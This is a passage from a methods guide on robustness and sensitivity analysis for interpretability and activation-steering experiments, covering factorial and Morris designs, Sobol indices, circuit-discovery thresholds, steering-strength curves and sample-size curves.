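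Another way to save runs is to keep only two values of each of the m choices and run all 2^m combinations, which statisticians call a two-level factorial design. With three choices, this takes eight runs. To estimate the effect of choice C, the analyst averages the four results with C changed and subtracts the average of the four with C at its baseline. Each estimate uses all eight runs, so it has less random error than in a one-at-a-time analysis, where each estimate uses only two.

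A fractional design runs only part of that grid. If −1 stands for a baseline value and +1 for an alternative, the analyst might run only the four specifications whose three codes multiply to +1. As Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea show, the estimate for A then comes from the same sum as the estimate for the interaction of B and C, so the analyst can't tell the two apart. Designs this small are therefore a poor choice for finding hidden reversals. Larger fractional designs can separate pairwise interactions, but they also save runs by assuming that some interactions are negligible.

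### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed a method in 1991 that repeats one-at-a-time analysis from many starting points. It works as follows:

1. Pick a specification at random.
2. Change one choice by a step Δ and compute the elementary effect, (new result − old result) / Δ.
3. From the new specification, without going back, change another choice, and continue in random order until every choice has changed once.
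4. Repeat from r random starting points.

Each path through m choices takes m + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per choice, so r paths take r(m + 1) runs. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, say r is usually between 10 and 50. Five choices with r = 10 need 60 runs, however many values each choice has.

The analyst then computes three numbers for each choice. The mean effect, μ, shows which way the choice moves the result on average. The mean absolute effect, μ\*, shows how much the choice matters. Campolongo and colleagues introduced μ\* because positive and negative effects can cancel in μ and make an important choice look unimportant. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, is large if the effect depends on the starting point, either because the choice interacts with others or because the response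 is curved.

In the invented example, the effect of A is −0.10 on a path that changes A first and −0.25 on a path that changes B first. This difference indicates an interaction that the ordinary one-at-a-time analysis missed. For choices without a natural order, such as the replacement value, the direction of a switch has no meaning, so the analyst can set Δ to 1 for any switch and rely on μ\*.

Campolongo and colleagues also extended the method to groups of inputs that change together. They tested it on a function with nine inputs in three groups, using ten paths, for a total of 10 × (3 + 1) = 40 runs. It ranked the groups correctly in two of three test cases. In the third, where the groups were almost equally important, it put two in the wrong order. So the method can separate important choices from unimportant ones with few runs, but it isn't suited to ranking choices of similar importance.

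### Random samples of specifications

An analyst can also estimate the share of specifications that support the claim by drawing specifications at random from the full grid. The estimate's precision depends on how many she draws and hardly at all on the size of the grid. If 80% of 200 random specifications support the claim, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, and the share in the whole grid is probably between 74% and 86%.

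Random sampling can find reversals that one-at-a-time analysis is certain to miss. Suppose that in the grid of 3,125 the effect reverses only when two particular choices each take one particular value, which happens in 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% of specifications. A random sample of 21, the same number as in the one-at-a-time analysis, has a 1 − 0.96^21 ≈ 58% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has a 98% chance. If the effect reverses in only 1% of specifications, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one reversal.

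The drawback is that a failing specification differs from the baseline in several ways, so the cause of the failure isn't obvious. The analyst can undo the changes one by one until the effect returns, which takes a few more runs. She also has to sample only defensible combinations.

### Splitting the variance with Sobol indices

A further method estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each choice. It uses Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Write y for the result and xᵢ for choice i. The first-order index is

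Sᵢ = Var[E(y | xᵢ)] / Var(y).

To compute it from a full grid, average the results for each value of the choice, take the variance of those averages, and divide by the variance of all results. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all choices except xᵢ)] / Var(y).

To compute the total index Tᵢ, the analyst holds all the other choices at one combination, takes the variance over the values of choice i, averages that variance over every combination of the others, and divides by the overall variance. The first-order index measures the choice's average effect, and the total index adds every interaction involving that choice. If Tᵢ is close to zero, the choice can stay at its baseline without much effect on the results. If the first-order indices add up to less than 1, the rest of the variance comes from interactions. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*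 (2025) notes that the total index does not show which interactions are responsible. With five choices, there are 26 possible interactions.

The variance across the four cells of the invented example is 0.0217. The cells average 0.225 with A at its baseline and 0.05 with A changed. The variance of those two averages is 0.0077, so A's first-order index is about 0.35. B's is 0.58, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.065. The total indices are therefore about 0.42 for A and 0.65 for B.

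The interaction that reverses the effect accounts for only 6.5% of the variance. Sobol indices measure how much results vary, and even a small change can reverse the sign of an effect, so an analyst who reports them still has to check the sign in each specification.

When the full grid is too large, the analyst can estimate the indices by sampling. She draws two random lists of N specifications. For each of the m choices, she makes another list by copying one of the two and taking that choice's values from the other. This gives m + 2 lists and N(m + 2) runs. Tarantola (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis as an ingredient of modelling*, used N = 512 on a function with two inputs, which took 2,048 runs. The estimated first-order indices were 0.106 and 0.897, and the true values were 0.106 and 0.894.

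With five choices, N = 512 means 3,584 runs, more than the 3,125 in the full grid, so it is better to run the grid and compute the indices exactly. Sampling saves runs in larger spaces. Ten choices of five values each give about 9.8 million specifications, but estimating the indices with the same N takes only 6,144 runs.

Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, applied the method to analyst choices in social science. In an earlier project, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their recorded decisions explained only 5% of the variation in their results. The new analysis sampled from 2.7 million possible specifications. Single choices explained about 30% of the variance, and four pairs of choices explained another 18%. The paper attributes the remaining 52%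 to combinations of three or more choices.

The 52% figure is probably too high, because it is what remains after subtracting the pairwise interactions large enough to distinguish from estimation error. With 14 choices there are 91 pairs, so the 52% may include many small pairwise interactions. The choice of which countries to include made the largest single contribution, about 23%, but changing the countries arguably changes the question. Even so, interactions of some kind explain most of the variation, and a one-at-a-time analysis would have detected none of them.

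### Choosing a design for a fixed budget

The table compares the costs if every choice has five values. The two-level design uses only two of them.

| Design | Runs | Five choices | Ten choices | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1) | 21 | 41 | Effects of single changes from the baseline |
| One at a time plus all pairs | 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1) + Σ(kᵢ − 1)(kⱼ − 1) | 181 | 761 | Interactions of two choices near the baseline |
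| Two-level factorial | 2^m | 32 | 1,024 | All interactions between the two values kept |
| Morris, r = 10 | r(m + 1) | 60 | 110 | Which choices matter, and whether their effects vary |
| Random sample | n | 300 | 300 | The share of specifications that support the claim |
| Sobol, N = 512 | N(m + 2) | 3,584 | 6,144 | Each choice's share of the variance |
| Full grid | Πkᵢ | 3,125 | 9,765,625 | Everything on the list |

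Before comparing these numbers with the budget, the analyst should leave out the choices that only reprocess stored outputs, such as the metric or a threshold applied after scoring. She can cross those with every other choice using little extra compute. If two of five choices only reprocess outputs, and each choice has five options, the full grid needs 125 runs instead of 3,125.

For the choices that remain:

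1. If the full grid fits the budget, run it.
2. If it doesn't, run the one-at-a-time analysis, then the grids for pairs that the plan names as likely to interact, then the specification that combines the most damaging alternatives.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on random specifications.
4. If there are too many choices for step 2, start with Morris screening, leave the choices with a small μ\* at their baselines, and return to step 1 with the others.
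5. Estimate Sobol indices by sampling only if the aim is to apportion the variance and the full grid is much larger than N(m + 2).

With a budget of 300 runs and five choices of five values, step 2 takes 21 runs for the one-at-a-time analysis, 32 for two pairs and one for the combined specification. That leaves 246 for random sampling, which gives a 92% chance of finding a failure that affects 1% of the grid. If the early results point to a pair that the plan did not name, the analyst can use some of those 246 runs for a grid of that pair and log the change.

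## Reading full curves over thresholds, layers, rank and strength

Plotting an experiment's result against a numerical setting gives a curve. A paper that reports only one threshold or one layer shows a single point on that curve. A reader can use the other points to check whether nearby settings give similar results and whether the set-up alone could have produced the result.

### Endpoints that hold by construction

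At the ends of its range, a choice can force an outcome that would be the same for any model and any hypothesis.

| Choice | What it controls | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How large an effect a connection needs to stay in the circuit | The circuit is the whole model and matches it perfectly | The circuit is empty and recovers nothing |
| Layer, when patching the residual stream | Where the intervention happens | Before the first layer, patching the tokens that differ recreates the other input | After the last layer, patching the final position copies the other run's output |
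| Rank | How many dimensions of the activation change | Rank zero changes nothing | Full rank patches the whole activation |
| Strength | How large a vector the analyst adds | Zero changes nothing | The vector swamps the activation, and the output hardly depends on the prompt |

The last outcome follows from normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each part of the model reads it. If the analyst adds αv to an activation h, the direction of the rescaled sum gets closer to that of v as α grows, whatever h was.

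None of these endpoints is evidence for a claim. The analyst can draw them as hollow markers and leave them out of any count of settings that support the result. They are still worth running to test the code, because a steering experiment that changes the output at strength zero has a bug.

Near an endpoint, the setting itself partly determines the result. For example, a circuit that keeps 95% of the connections will usually do well however the analyst chose them. To measure how much the setting contributes, the analyst can run a random control at the same setting, such as a random circuit of the same size, a random subspace of the same rank or a random vector of the same length. The gap between the original curve and the control curve is the evidence that the particular circuit, subspace or vector matters.

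### Thresholds and circuit size

In the version of ACDC that Makou and colleagues use, the search deletes a connection if the output of the circuit without it stays within a threshold τ of the full model's:

KL(full model ‖ circuit) < τ.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero for identical distributions and never negative, so at τ = 0 the search deletes nothing. As τ rises, the circuit shrinks and its output diverges from the model's. Other rules compare τ with the change in a score. Since deleting a connection can improve a score, these rules may delete some connections even at τ = 0.

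A single threshold therefore gives one trade-off between size and accuracy. The paper that introduced ACDC, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), illustrates the method with a circuit found at τ = 0.0575, but it evaluates the method over many thresholds with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This needs a reference circuit that the analyst takes to be correct. Each threshold gives one point with two coordinates:

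true positive rate = reference connections kept / all reference connections

false positive rate = other connections kept / all other connections.

The curve runs from (0, 0), where the search keeps nothing, to (1, 1), where it keeps everything. The area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking of connections and about 0.5 for a random one. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses this area to compare how well search methods recover circuits that researchers found by hand.

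The area under an ROC curve can be large even when most of a circuit's connections are wrong. Suppose a model has 100 reference connections and 10,000 others, and one threshold keeps 90 of the reference connections and 500 of the others. The true-positive rate is 0.90 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, so the point is near the ideal corner of the plot, but 500 of the circuit's 590 connections (85%) are wrong. The ACDC paper notes a related problem with its own curves, which is that most of the points come from runs that kept more than 10% of the connections, and these runs probably matter little for finding circuits.

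### Scoring the whole curve

A reference circuit found by hand may also be wrong. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid the problem in real models by measuring how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. They define faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the benchmark's two scores are

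CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. The two scores can rank methods differently when f exceeds 1. A method with f = 1.2 at most sizes and one with f = 0.8 have about the same CMD, but the first has the higher CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares methods on Llama 3.1 by their CMD.

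In practice, Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten sizes (k = 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), join the points with straight lines and measure the area between the curve and 1. At k = 1 the circuit is the whole model, so the distance from 1 is zero for every method, which noticeably affects the score. For example, a method that recovers nothing until it has the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75 instead of 1. Its distance from 1 stays at 1 up to k = 0.5, which contributes about 0.50, and then falls in a straight line to zero, which contributes 0.25. A CMD of 0.7 is therefore about what a random circuit gets, since random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark.

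The area also gives little weight to small circuits, because 90% of the range lies above k = 0.1. Suppose method A matches the model from 1% of the connections upwards, method B does so only from 10% upwards, and neither recovers anything at smaller sizes. Their CMDs are about 0.007 and 0.074. A tenfold difference in circuit size therefore changes the score by less than a tenth of the distance to a random circuit's score. Readers can easily see the difference if the analyst publishes the full curves with circuit size on a logarithmic axis.

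Methods can rank differently at one circuit size than over all sizes. EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, was the best method overall in the benchmark. Makou and colleagues compared it with ACDC at matched circuit sizes and found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but either one alone would give a very different impression of EAP-IG.

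Analysts also choose how to define size. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so a method that selects whole components reaches the size limit quickly. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, methods that scored components had CMDs of 0.27 and 0.38, while the same kinds of method applied to connections reached 0.03.

### Sweeping the share of units

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, by disabling parts of two language models. One of them, OLMoE, has 16 layers of 64 "experts" each, or 1,024 units in total. They ranked the units by how much each contributed while the model was being fine-tuned on transcripts of patients' speech, and then had to choose a threshold for how many of the top units to study.

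They tried selecting the top 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of units. For each share, they computed how highly the selected units ranked on several types of grammar test, and compared this profile with that of the top 2%. From 1% to 5%, the rank correlation with the 2% profile stayed above 0.85 in both models and for both types of aphasia.

Some of the agreement follows from how the sets are defined. The correlation at 2% is 1 because it compares the profile with itself. The other sets are nested, so the top 2% contains the whole top 1% and makes up two fifths of the top 5%. If the units' scores were independent noise, the expected correlations would still be about √(1/2) = 0.71 and √(2/5) = 0.63. A value above 0.85 exceeds both, so overlap alone doesn't explain the stability. Comparing separate slices, such as the top 2% with the next 3%, would avoid the overlap.

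The damage experiment has a better control. The researchers disabled the top-ranked 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of units, and each time also tested disabling an equal number of random units. Disabling more units lowered scores on a clinical language test in both cases, but disabling the top-ranked units lowered them further.

### Jumps that come from the metric

A sharp metric changes only when a quantity crosses a threshold. Accuracy is sharp because an answer is either right or wrong, while the logit difference is continuous. In this invented example, each step removes one more component and lowers the mean logit difference by 1. The logit differences for individual prompts vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an answer counts as right if its logit difference is above zero.

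| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |

All five components contribute equally, but a reader who sees only the accuracy would conclude that the first two do nothing and the fourth is crucial. Accuracy jumps where the mean crosses zero, and with harder prompts that start at 2.5, the jump would come one step earlier.

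The remedy is to plot a continuous metric beside the sharp one. If the jump appears in both, the sharp metric didn't create it. Accuracy may still be the right measure for a practical question, such as whether a damaged model remains usable, but the location of its jump is weak evidence about individual components.

Diagnostic cut-offs raise the same issue, so the size of a fall in score is more informative than the diagnosis. The clinical test used in the aphasia study treats any score below 93.8 out of 100 as aphasia, and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. A loss of 1.1 points would move even the highest-scoring model from "normal" to "aphasic".

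### Layers

Interventions on the residual stream should produce a smooth curve over layers, because each layer only adds an update to the stream, so a spike at one layer is worth checking. Steering often works best in the middle layers, since early layers may not have computed the concept yet and late layers leave little computation for the vector to influence. When the intervention targets single attention heads, a spike at one head is not suspicious, because heads with the same index in adjacent layers, such as head 6 in layer 9 and head 6 in layer 10, are unrelated components.

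Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) published a large set of layer curves in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards five behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination. For each behaviour they tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 combinations. They wanted to know whether a measurement that takes little compute could replace this search.

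The measurement is the discriminability index, d′. The analyst collects activations for responses that show the behaviour and for responses that don't, and projects both groups onto the line between their averages. Then

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √[(variance₁ + variance₂) / 2].

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. The calculation uses only the activations already used to compute the steering vector, so it requires no steered runs.

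On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer in the full search. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best recovered a median of 97%. These shortcuts took 5 and 15 steered runs, compared with 110 for the full search. They also bear on whether the best layer won the search by chance. Because d′ doesn't depend on the steering results, a layer that won by chance wouldn't be expected to have a high d′. The possibility of a chance winner still needs its own correction.

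Steering at the layer with the highest d′ sometimes works poorly, which is not visible in the medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at producing the behaviour was 36% without steering and 80% at the best layer, but only 48% at the layer with the highest d′. For sycophancy in the same model, accuracy was 86% without steering, 88% at the best layer, and 82% at the layer with the highest d′. Each test set had 50 questions, so a difference of two percentage points is a single question and could easily be noise.

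Hundia and colleagues then repeated the experiment with free-text answers, where the analyst must also choose which token positions supply the activations.

| Source of the steering vector | Top layer by d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
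| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Whether the shortcut works depends on which tokens the vectors are built from, which is separate from the choice of layer. An analyst who used only the last token of the response would have concluded that the layer with the highest d′ is a poor guide.

Layer numbers also need converting before they can be compared between models. The search covered the same 22 layers, 10 to 31, in every model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the search ran to the end of the network. Gemma-2-9B has 42, so it stopped about three quarters of the way through. Plotting results against relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, shows this difference in coverage.

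### Rank

Patching a subspace replaces only part of an activation. If P projects onto the chosen subspace, then

new activation = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

If the relevant information occupies a few dimensions, the effect should rise as the subspace grows to include them, then level off. A low-rank result is attractive because it suggests that the model stores a concept compactly, but it can mislead.

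The subspace may be too small to capture all the information, which makes a component look unimportant. Patching it can also create an effect that the model never produces by itself. Suppose an activation has two dimensions. The first differs between prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output if it varied, but it is always zero in practice. The base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (2, 0).

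Patching both dimensions gives (2, 0), and the output does not change. Patching only the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The difference (2, 0) has a component of √2 along that direction, so the patched activation is √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and its second dimension is 1, a value that never occurs on real inputs. A search for the most effective single direction could well pick this diagonal. A curve over rank shows the problem because the effect is present at rank one and vanishes at rank two.

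High-rank interventions are misleading because they also move other information. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models answering multiple-choice questions first work out the position of the correct answer and then look up its letter. Patching the whole activation moves both the position and the letter, and it did well at some layers but poorly on average. Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace for one variable at a time, separated position from letter at many layers.

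Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, varied the rank k of a steering method. They take the difference between the average activation for a concept and the average over all concepts, then project it onto k directions along which activations for the target concept vary more than those for the others. At full rank the projection removes nothing, so the method is the same as ordinary steering with a difference of averages.

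Xenos and colleagues deliberately built vectors from skewed examples, about 90% of which came from one cluster of topics. The unprojected vector then pointed largely towards that topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the same direction), and its steering score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The projected vector had a similarity of 0.071 and kept 88% of its score. Without such a test, a high-rank vector could look effective in a rank sweep while partly steering the topic.

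In the main experiments, the rank k was chosen separately for each concept and model from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The selected ranks for three personality traits varied widely.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Extraversion | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| Openness | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The difference in selected rank doesn't establish that openness is a simpler concept in Qwen than in Llama. Fixing k at 32 for every trait lowered Llama's average personality score only from 83.1 to 81.2 out of 100. If the curve is nearly flat, small random differences decide which rank scores highest, and that rank is almost no evidence of the concept's dimension. Across all five traits and three models, eight of the 15 selected ranks were either 1 or 32, the smallest and largest tried. When the largest rank tried is selected, the best rank may be higher still.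 Much higher ranks could have been tested in Llama, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

### Steering strength and dose-response curves

A plot of behaviour against steering strength resembles a drug's dose-response curve. The effect starts at zero and grows while the vector is small, but larger vectors eventually cause side effects. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured such curves for 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Expression of the target trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths, then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients.

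Reporting only the peak hides the loss of relevance and coherence under steering. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 when the researchers asked the model to adopt the trait instead.

The peak can also shift with other choices. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths. A comparison at one fixed strength could therefore favour either dataset size.

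The scorer can distort the high end of the curve in either direction. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". When strong steering reduced the text to repetition, these phrases disappeared and the scorer recorded no refusal. The scorer agreed with an independent judge 78% of the time overall but 50% at the largest coefficient, so some of the apparent decline in refusals may only reflect broken text. Hundia and colleagues faced the opposite risk, because a judge could score nonsense as hallucination and count a broken model as a success. They therefore accepted a strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses were reasonably fluent.

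A quality gate like this is another threshold to vary. Xenos and colleagues required scores of at least 85 out of 100 for both fluency and staying on task, then tried other cutoffs. The table shows the average improvement on the personality traits, relative to the unsteered models, for their method and for Linear-AcT, a competing method that shifts activations at several layers.

| Minimum quality | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
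|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Linear-AcT | 26% | 26% | 25% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

The new method leads at six of the seven gates and falls behind at 90. That last column calls for caution because Linear-AcT's score rises there from 24% to 25%. A stricter gate only removes candidate strengths, so the score should not have risen, and the column may average over a different set of cases.

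### Scaling strength to the activation

A vector of length 15 is 20% of an activation of length 75, but only 8% of one of length 188. Xenos and colleagues therefore express strength as a fraction of the activation's own norm, or length:

new activation = h + α‖h‖v̂,

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. If v̂ is perpendicular to h, then α = 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and α = 1 turns it by 45, in any layer of any model. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

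Khan and colleagues instead used a fixed grid of coefficients: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate directions. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, 73 of 100 features achieved this increase. At layer 24, the text became incoherent over much of the grid, and they left the layer out of their main analysis.

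They attribute the collapse to the activation norm, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22. They say the norm scales the force of each coefficient, so the same grid pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24. This can't be the whole explanation, because the push was no stronger relative to the activation. If it grows with the norm, it is the same fraction of the activation at both layers, and if it doesn't, it is a smaller fraction at layer 24. Layer 24 is 92% of the way through the model, and the few layers after it may be less able to absorb a disturbance. Scaling by the norm makes layers comparable, but the analyst still has to find where the text breaks down at each layer and choose the range accordingly.

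A grid that stops too early causes a different problem. At layer 36 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never reached the target. The analyst knows only that these features need a coefficient above 20, which is not evidence that they have no effect. Statisticians call such values censored, and any average of the remaining values should be reported with the censored share. In one set of features, raising the target from 5 to 20 percentage points increased that share from 3% to 30%. The paper's main finding, that features with many close neighbours need smaller coefficients, held at all four targets tried.

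The grid's spacing also limits precision. At layer 20 of the smaller model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at 2, 3 or 5. A feature recorded at 5 may have needed only 3.1.

### Flat stretches and sudden changes

Some jumps remain even with a continuous metric and a fine grid. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, offer a possible reason. They took two prompts, recorded the activation of the last token after the first layer for each, and moved from one activation to the other in small steps:

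h(α) = A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.

At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activation had moved from the one for prompt A. They divided this distance by its value at α = 1, so the curve has to start at 0 and end at 1, and only its shape is informative.

For prompts with similar meanings, the curve was nearly straight. For dissimilar prompts, it was flat at first, jumped near the middle, then flattened again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains large areas within which the output hardly changes, separated by narrow boundaries. They call these areas stable regions, a term that refers to activations, not analysis settings. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and absent in untrained models. They found similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

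If steering works the same way, a weak vector has little effect until it carries the activation across a boundary. A null result at low strength would then not be evidence that the direction is irrelevant, and the strength at which behaviour changes would indicate how far the activation was from a boundary. The analogy is imperfect because Janiak and colleagues moved between two activations that the model itself had produced, usually after the first layer. Steering can create activations that no prompt produces.

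An average over prompts can hide these jumps. If 100 prompts each switch suddenly from answering to refusing, but at strengths spread evenly from 2 to 6, the average refusal rate rises in a straight line, even though no single prompt responds gradually. Plotting some individual curves beside the average shows whether those prompts change suddenly or gradually, and adding grid points where the average changes fastest locates the switch more precisely.

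### Variation across behaviours and models

Curves for one behaviour in one model are a weak guide to others. Bas and Novak found that steering matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits (mean scores of 90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 and 89.1). They suggest that steering can amplify a general disposition more easily than it can supply facts about a specific person, such as Marie Curie. The ranking of categories also depended on the summary measure. Persona archetypes, such as pirates, had higher peaks on the strength curves than personality traits, but a lower mean score in the comparison with prompting.

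Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's token probabilities with those of an earlier layer. Its inventors had reported gains on first-generation Llama models. For each of ten models, Da Silva and colleagues searched over four groups of layers and then six values of a second setting. Even at the best setting found, accuracy on a test of truthfulness rose in only two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. Picking the best setting favours the method, so a fall at that setting is strong evidence that DoLa doesn't help those models on this test. Results for the other two methods, which add or insert vectors that represent a task, also varied widely between models after a search over every layer.

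A search over layers and strengths can fail because of a choice it kept fixed. Hundia and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B towards expressing a survival instinct in free text. With steering vectors averaged over the response, the best combination from all 22 layers and five strengths raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. With vectors from the last token before the response, the same search reached 0.99.

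## Sample size, random seed and temperature

Results may legitimately rise and fall across layers or steering strengths, because each setting intervenes on the model differently. Changing the sample size or random seed, however, doesn't change the quantity being estimated, so more data or more seeds should only narrow the interval around one answer. If the estimate drifts or reverses as the sample grows, the likely causes are noise, selection or a biased estimator. Temperature also controls randomness, but the term refers to three different settings, and changing some of them changes the quantity being estimated.

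### Sample-size curves

The standard error of an average over n independent prompts is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across prompts, so using four times as many prompts halves the width of the confidence interval. The numbers below are either invented or calculated for s = 1.

| Number of prompts | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
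| Estimate of a true effect of 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Average estimate without its sign, if no effect exists | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average of the best of 20 independent settings, if no effect exists | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The estimate of the true effect fluctuates at first, then stabilizes, and becomes a supported result at 400 prompts. Taking the absolute value of the effect biases the estimate upward, because random errors in both directions then count as positive. A search that keeps every connection whose effect exceeds 0.1 in either direction finds many false connections in a small sample and fewer in a large one. Picking the best of 20 settings inflates the result in the same way. Both biases are proportional to 1/√n, so plotting the estimate against 1/√n gives a straight line that approaches zero as n grows.

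To draw a sample-size curve, the analyst can:

1. Put the prompts in random order and take the first 50, 100, 200 and so on, so that each sample contains the previous one.
2. Rerun the whole analysis at each size, including any search or threshold, and compute an interval.
3. Plot the estimate and interval against sample size, on a logarithmic axis.
4. Repeat with several random orders, since a single order can drift by luck.

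Nested samples share prompts, so the curve looks smoother than it would with separate samples. The difference between the average over the first n prompts and the average over all N has a standard error of s√(1/n − 1/N), where s is the standard deviation across prompts. With s = 1, n = 100 and N = 400, the standard error is 0.087. A fall from 0.30 at 100 prompts to 0.10 at 400 would be 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces.

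The analyst should fix the final sample size in advance. Testing at five equally spaced sample sizes and stopping at the first significant result raises a 5% false-positive rate to about 14%.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), which studies clinical notes rather than model internals, reports a typical curve of agreement against sample size. Agreement between different prompts was 0.70 in two sets of 150 notes, 0.67 at 500 notes, 0.66 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 5,000. The paper concludes that the measure has converged because the intervals overlap. This is a lenient test, because two independent estimates with equal standard errors differ significantly once they are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals still overlap until they are 3.9 apart. The decline is small and may be chance, but the value from 5,000 notes is the one to quote.

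*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) selects the 10,000 most important parameters for adapting a small language model to maths problems. Selections based on 10, 25 and 50 examples shared 94.8%, 96.6% and 98.2% of their parameters with the selection based on 100. Random selections would share less than 0.1%, so even ten examples gave a fairly stable selection. The 100% overlap at 100 examples holds by construction because it compares the selection with itself, as the aphasia study did at 2%.

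### Bootstrap intervals and independent units

When no formula gives the confidence interval, the analyst can use the bootstrap. She draws n prompts at random from her n prompts, with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. She reruns the analysis on this sample and repeats the process at least 100 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. If the method averages a score over prompts, she can store each prompt's score and resample the scores, which takes no further model runs.

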